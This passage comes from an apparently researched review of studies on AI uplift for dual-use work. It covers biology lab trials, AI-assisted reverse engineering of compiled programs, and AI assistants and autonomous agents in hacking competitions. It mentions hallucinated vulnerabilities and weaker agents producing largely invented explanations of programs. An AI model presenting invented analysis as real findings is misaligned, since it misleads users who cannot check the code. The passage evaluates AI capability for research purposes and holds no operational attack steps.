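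Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues later analysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that needed only a computer. A lack of hands-on skill may therefore explain less of the low uplift than it first appeared to. The result could change with better models, even if novices' skills don't improve.

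The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used only computer-based tasks and found the large gains in accuracy described earlier. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of questions and problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison partly reflects their time limit.

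The design was also weaker than in the other two trials. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI, in a fixed order. The other 47 worked under one condition each, usually on a single task. Alternating compares people with themselves, so differences in ability matter less, but with so few people it is harder to know how far the result applies to others.

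The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, perhaps because the novices asked poor questions or overruled good answers. AI help still improved the novices' results by a large amount, but they could have gained more by handing in the best answer a model could give.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast between the two biology studies. In a written test, the novice may only have to recognise a good answer from the model and submit it. In a laboratory, the novice has to turn advice into action, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Although RAND's attack chains took place entirely on computers, they were more like the laboratory work, because a chatbot could suggest a command but the participant had to run it and make sense of the result.

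This suggests that iterative refinement may have held novices back more than a lack of information. The trial did not measure that directly, and mistakes by the models could have had the same effect. But a chatbot has only the information its user gives it, and a beginner may leave out important output. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found a similar limit in live hacking contests, where novices' poor prompts led to errors. Sperisen and colleagues later gave RAND's challenges to agents that could run commands and read the output themselves, and the agents solved all of them.

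## An experiment on understanding compiled programs with AI help

RAND's trial measured whether people could carry out an attack. Someone looking for an unreported flaw must first work out what the target does. For most commercial software, this takes reverse engineering, because outsiders can't see the source code.

Programmers write source code with readable names such as "check_password" and comments that explain the difficult parts. A compiler translates the code into processor instructions and discards most of what only helped human readers. A decompiler can turn the instructions back into something like source code, but "check_password" may now be "sub_1A40", and its variables "v4" and "v5". An analyst has to guess what each part does and rename it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI and reverse engineering, concludes that this work still relies heavily on experts because each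 automated technique recovers only part of what the compiler removed.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested how much language models help with reverse engineering. They first surveyed 153 people who did reverse engineering. About a third used language models for it often or always, a third sometimes and a third rarely. Two-thirds found the models useful only some of the time. The most common use was summarising a function (a block of code that does one job), which 64% had tried. Only 17% had asked a model to find vulnerabilities. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and looked for people with experience of these tools, so the survey can't show how common AI use is among reverse engineers in general.

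### Two programs, one with AI help

In the experiment, 48 of these people each analysed two purpose-built programs, with AI features available for only one, chosen at random. Half described themselves as novices and half as experts. The experts had six years of experience on average and the novices two, so the novices were probably closer to RAND's technical participants than to its beginners.

One program was a small server that accepts commands over a network, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They could study the programs in IDA Pro, a widely used reverse-engineering tool, but couldn't run them.

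With the AI features on, a participant could click on a function and have a model summarise it, suggest names, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. Participants could also use a chat window. All of these features count as chatbot assistance. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 uses of AI.

Two researchers separately graded each explanation. Each program had seven checkpoints, plus an eighth point for a fully correct solution. The graders agreed on 98% of the points.

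### Faster understanding for novices

Basque and colleagues calculated an "understanding rate" by dividing each score by the minutes spent. Novices earned about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a 98% gain when calculated from the unrounded rates. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Experts averaged about 0.08, and AI did not significantly change their rate.

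The number of points earned per minute can rise without anyone understanding more, because people may simply stop sooner. Someone who earns 4 points in 80 minutes averages 0.05 points per minute, while someone who gives up after 40 minutes with 3 points averages 0.075. Basque and colleagues don't report how much of the novices' gain came from higher scores and how much from shorter sessions.

The scoring also favoured a task that language models do well, since five of the 14 checkpoints were for naming a standard algorithm, such as a well-known encryption method. A novice could earn these points by clicking on the right function and copying the answer. Knowing which algorithm a program uses is useful, but working out how the program could fail takes much more understanding.

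The evidence that AI helped novices is stronger than the evidence that it brought them up to the experts' level. The second claim rests on finding no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and with 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Rates also varied widely. The ten best participants with AI averaged 0.17 points per minute, and the ten worst averaged 0.02. Novices made up five of the ten best and nine of the ten worst.

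Experts may also have gained a little. In their statistical tests, the researchers treated the sessions with and without AI as if different people had done them, so differences in skill between people could have hidden a modest improvement.

*REx86* (2025) reports a smaller classroom experiment, in which 43 students had three hours to work out the purpose of one piece of malware. The success rate was 53% with a model trained for this kind of code, 31% with the general version of the same model, and 33% without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant, and only nine students worked without AI. The models were small enough to run on a single PC, so the result is weak evidence about the larger models that Basque and colleagues used.

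### Standard algorithms and custom code

AI changed where the experts spent their time, but not their overall rate. With AI, they were much faster on four functions that used standard algorithms. Basque and colleagues summarise this gain as up to 2.4 times faster, although they report at least 248% in their detailed results. The experts with AI were much slower on two functions with custom code, and they returned to one of them up to 14 times more often.

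EURECOM, the French institute where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the study that experts often used the time they saved to examine the custom code. Another possible explanation is that poor AI summaries of that code slowed them down. Viewing times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Recognising standard algorithms is also only a small part of the work. If it takes 10 minutes of a 65-minute session, doing it 2.4 times as fast saves about 6 minutes. An expert is more likely to get stuck on the custom code, where the models of the time helped least.

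### More names without more understanding

Participants with AI ended up with more names, comments and data types in their decompiled code. The average rose from 54 to 84 for experts (56%) and from 41 to 67 for novices (63%). Both increases are below the "at least 66%" in the paper's summary.

Additions that people made themselves were associated with higher understanding scores, but those that the AI inserted directly were not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces the analyst to commit to a theory of what the code does. That is plausible, but the association could also arise because people who already understand a function find it easier to name.

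For standard algorithms, 85% of the AI's function names were right, compared with 66% of the names people chose. For the other functions, 57% of the AI's names were right, compared with 65% of people's, but this difference was not significant.

Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, tested machine-generated names and types more directly. They asked 40 students and professionals about four short pieces of decompiled code, some of which had these labels added by a model trained for this purpose. The labels made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. In the code for one question, the model had attached two sensible labels to the wrong items. Almost everyone without the labels answered correctly, while nearly half of those with them got it wrong. The people who answered correctly tended to check how the code used each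 item instead of trusting its label.

Participants still preferred the machine-generated names. Similarly, 44 of the 48 people in Basque and colleagues' study agreed that AI had helped them understand functions faster. These included at least 20 of the 24 experts, even though the experts' overall rate barely changed. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on opinions. For example, *BinXSight* (2026) reports that 27 experienced reverse engineers rated its AI summaries of whole programs highly, but ratings can't show that the summaries improved anyone's work.

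### Suggested vulnerabilities

Understanding a program helps with ideation, because an attacker who knows what each function does can decide where to look for a weakness. A vulnerability suggested by AI is already a candidate idea, which someone still has to validate.

Participants asked for such suggestions only 34 times, and those who asked more often tended to have lower understanding scores. The suggestions may not have caused the lower scores, since people who were already lost may have been more likely to ask. But they clearly harmed three participants, who reported a nonexistent memory error in the server program after the AI suggested it. These three spent more than twice as long as average on the functions involved, and according to the conference slides of Basque and colleagues, all three handed in a wrong solution early.

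The slides count these as 3 hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That understates the risk of asking the AI to find vulnerabilities, because 3 false leads from about 34 such requests is about 9%. Neither figure includes false suggestions that users spotted and ignored. One expert, for instance, mentioned that the AI had suggested a memory error that turned out to be wrong.

AI did not make mistakes more common overall. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, 10 from sessions with AI and 10 from sessions without it. EURECOM's summary says that AI caused false leads in about 20% of sessions, which doesn't fit this even split. It also says that experts often followed false suggestions. The paper does report that false vulnerabilities harmed some experts, but not how many.

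The design of the tool may explain why the same models were better at summarising code than at finding vulnerabilities. The click features sent the model one function at a time. One function is often enough to recognise a standard algorithm, but whether code is dangerous usually depends on the rest of the program. For example, copying text without checking its length is harmless if another function has already limited the length. A model given only the function that does the copying may report a flaw that isn't there.

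Participants also could not run the programs to see whether a suggested flaw had any effect, as people can outside the experiment and in most hacking competitions. The study may therefore exaggerate how long a false lead would delay a real attacker. It provides almost no evidence on variant generation or iterative refinement, since nobody could try an attack and learn from the result.

### How the fastest participants used AI

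The ten participants with the highest understanding rates did not use AI significantly more or less than the ten with the lowest. They did use it differently:

- They made 1.7 requests per function on average, compared with 3.4.
- They made about half as many requests about the longer functions.
- Nine of the ten made all their requests about a function the first time they opened it.

Only two people outside the top ten worked in this last way. Asking for a summary and then renaming the function by hand was also associated with a higher rate. Previous experience with AI for reverse engineering made no clear difference.

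These habits may result from success rather than cause it. Someone who understands a function at once has no reason to keep asking about it, as a confused person would. Long functions are also the most likely to confuse people. To find out whether the habits help, researchers would have to assign them to people at random.

### Newer models on the same programs

The models in the experiment are now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, later gave the two programs to nine newer models, which worked alone as agents. Three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) understood both programs about as well as the ten best human participants. Their test this time could rule out a gap of more than one point out of seven, which is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference. The three agents took about 11 minutes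 per program, while the best participants took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

The other six models did less well. A weakness of the comparison is that some of the models may have seen the programs' source code, which was public before they finished training. The programs are also small. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that the decompiled code of 39% of the Windows applications was too long even for models that can take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once.

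Even so, the finding that experts gain little from AI is now doubtful, at least for small programs. An expert could have an agent's explanation after 11 minutes and spend the rest of the session checking it. Nobody in the newer study worked with an agent, so the time this would save is unknown. The models' poor record on custom code and vulnerabilities also looks dated. Several checkpoints were for spotting the programs' flaws, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found real vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

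The findings about people are more likely to last. Human participants returned to the same functions repeatedly, while the three strongest agents rarely did. The best agents also never renamed anything or added a comment, although their tools allowed it. Naming things by hand may therefore help people keep track of a program in a way that these agents don't need. This matters less to an attacker who only wants a working answer and is happy to leave understanding the program to the agent.

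The tendency to trust a plausible label could matter more. In 12 of the newer study's runs, weaker models barely examined the program and still produced a full explanation, which was largely invented and scored zero. A novice who can't read the code has little but the explanation to judge by. Better models will make such failures rarer, but people may then have less reason to check.

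## What players did with AI assistants in live hacking competitions

Players in hacking competitions can try an attack and revise it when it fails, which participants in Basque and colleagues' experiment could not do. If the players' AI assistant keeps a record, researchers can read how they chose an approach, what they did when it failed, and whether they checked the model's suggestions. Sperisen and colleagues write that participants in RAND's trial generally struggled even with AI help, and such records may help explain why.

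The most detailed record comes from researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia. In February 2026, they reported on a 24-hour, in-person contest with 17 new challenges and 41 study participants. Players could use a chat assistant running their choice of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. Players ran the suggested commands and submitted the flags themselves. The logs contain 168 conversations and 2,299 messages from 38 people, and one researcher labelled what was happening in them.

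The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't measure how much AI helped the players. People who enter a hacking contest and agree to have their conversations logged may differ from other novices, and probably differ more from criminals.

### Handing over the whole task

Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, 63% expected to ask it to confirm their answers, and 61% expected to refine solutions together with it. In the logs, however, the most common behavior was delegating a task to the assistant, at 38%, while confirming answers, refining solutions together and rejecting suggestions averaged 16%. Most often, participants pasted in the entire challenge and asked the assistant to solve it.

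The survey counted people who expected to use a method at all, while the logs measured how often they used it, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Someone who expected to use trial and error and then did so on a quarter of the puzzles would have predicted correctly. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. The researchers labelled 398 instances of delegation, 210 of them for a whole challenge, and 120 of trial and error.

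High-scoring teams tended to hand whole challenges to the AI assistant early on, then split the work into smaller tasks as the contest continued. The researchers suggest these teams were collecting the easy points first. Low-scoring teams instead started with specific questions and ended up asking the assistant what to try next.

Xi and colleagues found that players relied heavily on the models in their 2025 contest at CSAW, an international student-run security event. They examined 48 conversations from teams that used AI as a chatbot. In 29 of these (60%), the model led both the search for a weakness and the planning. Those conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten where the person and the model reasoned together, but a short conversation may just mean that the puzzle was easy. The count of who led is also approximate, because another AI model labeled the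 conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked.

Students on a security course behaved differently. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to an AI tutor while solving CTF-style coursework in spring 2025. Only 3.5% of the messages asked for a full solution, while 35% asked the tutor to check or fix something. But the researchers had told the tutor, which ran on GPT-4o, to guide students with questions instead of giving answers. Some students may also have broken the rules by getting answers from another chatbot. Competition players have much more reason to delegate when time is limited and the assistant will attempt the whole puzzle.

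### Where refinement broke down

Most players in the 24-hour contest said beforehand that they preferred to understand any code from the AI before running it. But after the assistant suggested a command or script, players took a median of 23 seconds to send back the output. When it proposed next steps, they took a median of 14 seconds to approve them or carry them out. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and thought players were essentially serving as an interface between the model and the computer.

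A player can read one short command in 23 seconds, so the timing alone doesn't prove carelessness. Rejections were also rare. The researchers put them at under 1%, although their own counts of 23 rejections and 520 suggested commands and pieces of code give about 4%. Neither figure would count a suggestion as rejected if the player ignored it without saying so.

On harder challenges, players who knew little about hacking fell into what the researchers call "rabbit holes". They gave the model too little context at the start, it settled on a wrong approach, and they kept revising that approach. The failure was in ideation, so refinement could not fix it. The reviewer saw the same problem in the logs of agents working alone.

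Some players stopped refining and asked for the whole answer again. Among the weakest teams, 23% of requests to solve an entire challenge led to another request to solve the same one. The researchers compare this to playing a slot machine. They report that repeat requests succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' tasks overall. The 13% figure is doubtful because an appendix defines it as the share of cases that ended in failure, which would reverse the finding.

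Even if 13% is right, it doesn't show that asking again is a bad tactic. Suppose half the puzzles are easy, with a 50% chance that any request succeeds, and half are hard, with a 4% chance. First requests then succeed 27% of the time. Players repeat only the requests that failed, which are mostly for hard puzzles, so second requests succeed 20% of the time and third requests 14%. The success rate halves even though, on any given puzzle, a repeated request is as likely to succeed as the first.

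A better objection is that these players asked again in the same conversation without adding new information. The model's earlier attempts were still in its context, so its next answer was more likely to be a variant of the old idea than a new one.

Tompkins and colleagues found similar loops among their students. They call about half of the longer conversations "reactive" because students mostly pasted in code and error messages and waited for a diagnosis. In the rest, which they call "proactive", students asked more specific questions. Students completed 87.5% of challenges with reactive conversations and 90.7% with proactive ones. The gap reached 14.3 percentage points in the hardest part of the course, but wasn't statistically significant in any single part. Confused students may also be more likely to have reactive conversations, so the style may not explain the lower completion rate.

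The quality of the feedback may matter as much as the style of conversation. In the reverse engineering part of the course, the target program's output showed exactly what was wrong with each input. This was the only part where students in reactive conversations did not do significantly worse than those who asked just a few quick questions. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that these students didn't have to guess why an attempt had failed. Real targets rarely give such detailed feedback, so a novice attacker would have to guess more.

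### What skilled players added

Players in the 24-hour contest who rated themselves as skilled with AI succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those who rated their AI skills as low. These rates exclude 221 of the 663 tasks because the researchers couldn't tell how they ended, so the real gap could be quite different. Skilled users also saw fewer AI errors. Nearly all of the refusals came up in beginners' conversations, including one in which the player asked outright for a target's social security number.

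Skill with AI seemed to make up for some lack of hacking knowledge. Among players who knew a lot about AI but little about hacking, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those who knew little about either. The 91% could represent just 10 of 11 people. Only three players knew hacking but not AI, so there is almost no evidence here about experienced hackers who are new to these tools.

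Players rated their own skill with AI, and those who are good with it may also be better programmers or more persistent. Among the students on the security course, neither previous security knowledge nor how often they used AI elsewhere predicted whether they completed a challenge. But frequent use isn't the same as skill, and the students completed most of the challenges, so any effect may have been hard to detect.

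The logs show that skilled players told the assistant what they thought was going on, what they had seen and which results mattered. For example, one high-scoring team noticed that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, and told the assistant.

On a hard challenge involving firmware from an unfamiliar device, one team gave its AI assistant its own observations and solved the entire first part, getting further than any agent working alone. Another team added little of its own and made no progress. On an easier coding challenge, the first team pasted in only the instructions, and its assistant did no better than the agents. These few conversations can't prove that the extra context explains the first team's success, but they suggest that the team's general ability wasn't enough without it.

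One team in the CSAW contest built similar habits into its instructions to the model, requiring every reply to give two ranked hypotheses, one next input to try, and the expected result. The team could then quickly see whether the actual result fitted the model's theory. Few other teams were this careful. Xi and colleagues found validation in 19 of the 48 conversations and what they call "blind iteration" in 26.

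One player in the 24-hour contest who had no experience in any type of hacking challenge also worked this way, repeatedly asking the assistant for information and using the answers to give it new tasks. This player solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among people with no experience. The player said the assistant made some of these solutions possible, but that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

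That is partly a problem of coming up with ideas, and chatbots may help with it. When Tompkins and colleagues asked students what the tutor was most and least useful for, 119 praised its help with finding a direction and 50 criticised it. For debugging, 49 praised its help and 54 criticised it. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one computer science student with no hacking experience, who also co-wrote the paper. It reports that an AI agent helped mainly by providing an overview and structure at the beginning. These findings are all opinions, which proved unreliable in the study of compiled programs.

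### Agents on the same challenges

The William & Mary and IBM researchers also gave the 17 challenges to four agents, running each with the three models available to players. A proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 did best. It solved 12 challenges, which would have placed it second among the human teams, and used $95 in model fees. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same model, solved 11 and would have tied for third.

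The researchers say the best agent needed about a fifth of the time, or roughly four hours. But the average times they report per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours, so the four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved.

The researchers conclude that the players' poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the models did. The comparison between players and agents only partly supports this, because the agents could run commands and read the output directly, while players had to copy text between a chat window and their own computers. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the researchers reported Claude Code's best result from six versions of its instructions. Some of the players' disadvantage may have come from the chat window, and the same people might have done much better with an agent.

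The design of an agent made a large difference too. One that researchers had built for an academic benchmark solved only 3 of the 17 challenges with Sonnet 4.5, while the best agent solved as many with Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model. The more successful agents could install software and type commands freely. The others had a fixed set of tools that sometimes couldn't interact with the target, which left them unable to refine even a good idea for an attack.

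*STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that a team using an agent built on a general-purpose model won a four-hour live contest at Florida State University in November 2025, with 215 points to the best human team's 205.

The William & Mary and IBM researchers say that agents did worse than people at reverse engineering by about 10 percentage points, but that figure is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. On average, about 20% of human teams solved each challenge, compared with 17% of the 12 combinations of agent and model. The two best agents each solved two of the three. The agents trailed people most on a cryptography challenge, which 63% of human teams solved but only 4 of the 12 combinations did. The researchers call cryptography the most agent-friendly category.

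No agent solved any of the five challenges that were hardest for AI. People solved only two of them, with one team solving each.

Agents often failed because they kept returning to the same wrong idea, or because their computer lacked something they needed. One agent had to analyse a program with a graphical interface on a computer with no display, and used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person with reverse-engineering experience then told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and got it to look more widely through the program. With this help, the agent found the flag.

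With occasional human help like this, the best agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed, and its new score would have won the contest. The helpers were the agent's developers, who already knew where it had failed, so an ordinary user might not do as well. Still, a person who could recognise a dead end helped where more attempts by the agent had not.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes some more obvious limits of AI help. At the Insomni'hack contest, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three were an eight-gigabyte challenge too large for the tools, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required players to manipulate the organisers in person.

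### Human-steered, hybrid and autonomous teams

The CSAW contest allowed a more direct comparison, because teams could choose how much of the work to hand over to AI. In the main part of the 2025 contest, they had ten days to solve 16 challenges. The 17 human-steered teams solved 2.7 on average, the two autonomous teams 5.5, and the three hybrid teams 7.7. (The detailed results for the human-steered teams average 3.2, still well below the other two groups.) The table shows the average share of teams that solved each challenge.

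| Type of challenge | Number of challenges | Human-steered | Autonomous | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 4 | 38% | 63% | 60% |
| Web applications | 3 | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs) | 5 | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Miscellaneous | 1 | 18% | 50% | 100% |

Xi and colleagues conclude that autonomous and hybrid teams had the clearest advantage on challenges that required repeated testing and tool use, such as binary exploitation. This makes sense, since an agent can test an idea without waiting for a person to copy the output.

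The numbers support it only weakly, though. In binary exploitation, the autonomous teams' success rate was about four times that of the human-steered teams, compared with 1.6 times in cryptography. But in percentage points, the gap was smaller in binary exploitation (15 points) than in cryptography (25 points). The autonomous teams' 20% success rate in binary exploitation also comes from a single challenge that both of them solved.

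The hybrid teams' lead in reverse engineering fits the example of the agent without a display, which was stuck until a person advised it. But the three hybrid teams found only four solutions in total, while the two teams they were compared with found none.

The teams chose their own methods, which weakens the comparison further. The organisers offered up to 25% extra credit for autonomous or custom-built systems, even if they solved nothing. The credit didn't affect the number of flags, but it gave strong programmers, who might also have done well with a chatbot, a reason to build an agent. The best human-steered team solved eight challenges, more than either autonomous team.

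The averages also leave out teams that failed completely. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took part and 22 made a valid submission with at least one solved challenge. If two of the other 16 had built autonomous agents that solved nothing, counting them would have lowered the average for autonomous teams to 2.75, about the same as the published average for human-steered teams. Counting failed human-steered teams would have lowered their average too. Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy caused the higher scores.

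### Players with newer agents

These contests used AI models from 2025, and the way people compete has changed since then. Macaulay and colleagues report that players noticed a sudden improvement in January and February 2026, when models became able to take in a whole challenge and a long series of results at once. They describe the player as having become a middleman who validates the AI's output. Their evidence comes from their own experience of competitions, public discussions and three interviews, so it can't show how common this role is.

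Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes how AI changed competition for one player, who came fifth at the BSidesSF contest in 2025 while playing alone. The player estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. By then, the top ten teams had fully automated their solving.

A novice who uses one of these agents doesn't need to write good prompts at every step or copy output back and forth, so the habits that held players back in 2025 may matter less. But outside a competition there is no flag to confirm success, so the novice still has to judge whether the agent has succeeded.

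## What competition scoreboards show

Scoreboards from hacking competitions cover thousands of players, compared with dozens for chat logs. A scoreboard records which teams solved which challenges and when, but not how they solved them or what they would have scored without AI, so even results from very large contests are consistent with several explanations.

### NeuroGrid's two headline figures

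The largest direct comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. It had 36 challenges across nine categories and four difficulty levels. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents and 958 were human-only. People on the AI teams oversaw their agents, so those teams' results reflect people and AI working together. As in the CSAW contest, teams chose their own methods, so those with agents may have been better programmers to begin with.

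In March 2026, Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reported that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. But the same document gives the solve rates as 27% and 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

One reason for the difference is that Hack The Box worked out a separate ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Imagine a contest with just two challenges:

| Challenge | Human-only teams | AI teams | Ratio |
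|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 30% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Harder | 2% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Average | 16% | 27% | 3.2 |

The AI teams solve 1.7 times as many challenges overall, but the harder challenge raises the average ratio to 3.2. Hack The Box says it chose this method to keep challenges with many participants from dominating the results, but the method lets rarely solved challenges dominate them instead.

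The two figures also seem to describe different sets of teams. The improvement from 16% to 27% on the document's cover is for teams that completed at least one challenge, while the 3.2 covers every team that attempted one. Among the AI teams, 87 of 120 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Including the teams that solved none lowers the average solve rates to about 20% for AI teams and 7% for human-only teams, a ratio of 2.7. If the two figures do cover different teams, the choice of teams explains more of the gap between 1.7 and 3.2 than the averaging does.

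The results by difficulty support this interpretation. Human-only teams solved 19.1% of the very easy challenges and 5.9% of the easy ones. Their average across all four levels was 16%, so most of the challenges were almost certainly very easy.

Teams that solved nothing may have lacked skill or left after looking at one puzzle. A team that takes the trouble to connect an agent to a contest is probably less likely to leave early, so the 3.2 figure may partly reflect the teams' commitment.

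### Medium challenges and the best teams

The AI teams' advantage was 2.4 times on very easy challenges, 3.9 times on medium ones and 3.0 times on hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that hard challenges require creativity that AI lacks.

The ratio between the two groups' solve rates peaked on medium challenges, but AI probably accounted for the most extra flags on the easiest ones. The AI teams were 23.5 percentage points ahead of human-only teams on very easy challenges (42.6% against 19.1%) and 14.2 points ahead on easy ones (20.1% against 5.9%). The ratio on medium challenges was 3.9, so even if human-only teams had solved them as often as easy ones, the AI teams would have been only about 17 points ahead.

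The fall in the ratio on hard challenges may come from a few complete failures. Three of the 36 challenges went unsolved by any AI team, and each adds a ratio of zero to the average. If nine challenges were hard, including these three, the other six would need an average ratio of about 4.5 for the hard challenges to average 3.0. A ratio of 4.5 is higher than the ratio for medium challenges.

Some of those failures could be bad luck, because there were so few AI teams. If 1% of teams can solve a challenge, with or without AI, about ten of the 958 human-only teams should solve it. The chance that none of the 120 AI teams solves it is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

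The same imbalance affects the most quoted result, that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Even if AI made no difference, the best team would come from the larger, human-only group 89% of the time (958 ÷ 1,078). The result proves that a very good team could solve every challenge without an agent in 2025, but it is weak evidence that people without AI were better than people with it.

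AI teams were 1.4 times as fast as human-only teams overall and 2.9 times as fast in the top 10% of each group. In the top 5%, they were 4.1 times as fast, though their solve rate was only 1.69 times as high. However, 5% of 120 is six teams, so a few excellent ones could have produced most of this difference in speed.

Like those in RAND's trial, these timings leave out everyone who failed, which can understate the gain from AI. This omission matters less among the top teams, most of whom would have solved the challenge anyway, so it may account for part of the rise from 1.4 to 4.1.

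### Six years of picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University has run picoCTF, a contest mainly for students, since 2013. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared its results from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 contest had 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams, and its results on hard challenges differed sharply from those of earlier years.

| Measure | Earlier contests | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
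| Median time until any team solved a hard challenge | about 40 minutes (2024 and 2025) | 5 minutes |
| Average solve rate on hard challenges | 5–7% | above 18% |
| Share of hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | 71–92% | 100% |
| Active newcomers who solved at least one hard challenge | 20–26% (2021, 2023 and 2024) | nearly half |
| US school teams that solved at least one hard challenge | about one in five (2025) | half |

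The top fifty teams all solved everything, so only their finishing times separated them. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours.

The fall in first-solve times to five minutes is the most striking of these results, but it is little evidence about ordinary players. Each time depends only on the fastest of almost 3,000 teams, so a handful of teams with good agents could have set nearly all of them. The tripled solve rate is better evidence of a change across the field, because a small group could not have caused it.

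Kearns and colleagues infer that AI was the main cause, but they did not observe which tools players used. They consider three other explanations. They say the challenges were about as difficult as in earlier years, and they argue that leaked answers usually cause a late burst of solutions among weaker players, whereas the 2026 solutions came as soon as the contest opened. Both arguments are reasonable, although the first relies on the organisers' own judgement of difficulty.

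Their answer to the third explanation, that 2026 attracted more talented players, is weaker. They argue that talent would have raised everyone's results, but returning players did worse than before. Of the 800 players who came back in 2022, 84% improved their percentile (their position relative to the rest of the field), compared with only 41% of the 3,824 who came back after 2023.

An influx of talented newcomers could also produce this pattern, because a player's percentile depends on how everyone else scores. A player who doubles their score can still fall in the rankings if most others triple theirs. AI is still the more likely cause of such a sudden change, but the returning players' results don't help show that.

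Kearns and colleagues accept that a stronger field explains part of the 43-point drop. They also suspect that some returning players relied on AI and learned less. That could be true, and they report that returning players improved less on hard challenges too. But everyone in the earlier group returned in the same year, when the organisers had also expanded the set of challenges, so the 84% may have been unusually high. Nobody tested these players without AI, so the data can't show whether anyone's skill declined.

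### AI entrants and the strongest human teams

Organisers have also had AI agents compete directly against people. Kearns and colleagues report that five of eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges in a Hack The Box contest in April 2025, but the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two tournaments, organised by the research group Palisade, in which agents beat most of their human opponents. One team spent about 500 hours building its agent, while another spent 17 hours improving prompts for existing models.

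By 2026, many of the human opponents also had AI. Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, invited an AI system to its July final. The system, built by the university KAIST and the contest's own security forum, competed without human help against 20 teams that had qualified from a field of 3,333 people.

*KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report from the venue, says the AI was 18th an hour into the 24-hour final and 7th three hours later. It finished 18th. The same system came second in the contest for individuals under 19, according to *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026).

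The scores are uncertain evidence that the AI quickly solved the easy challenges and then got stuck. Each challenge lost value as more teams solved it, so the AI's early points would have shrunk while others caught up. The organisers also said that many teams had solved challenges but were holding back their answers to check them, so some of the teams the AI passed by early afternoon may already have solved more challenges than it had.

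유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that a strategy of combining several AI models decided who won, so the AI system that placed 18th was not competing only against unaided people. Its rank suggests that expert teams with AI could do better than this particular system by itself, but it can't show how much of their lead came from their expertise and how much from better models.

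The DEF CON final in August 2026 was a harder test for people, and its results are even more difficult to interpret. 김 (2026), in *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선*, reports that an all-Korean team came second for the first time, and that Korean players were also on the teams in third, fourth and fifth place. According to Georgia Tech, which had students on the team Blue Water, teams had to protect their own systems as well as attack, and they could keep working overnight between sessions. Blue Water combined six other teams, including the winners of Codegate. With so many experts on one team, a ranking is very weak evidence of what AI contributed.

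The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) makes a more explicit claim about a smaller DEF CON contest on hacking cars. It says it beat 83 teams by combining AI analysis with expert judgement, and solved every challenge in half the 50 hours allowed. But this comes from a press release about its own victory, and the company had already finished third the year before.

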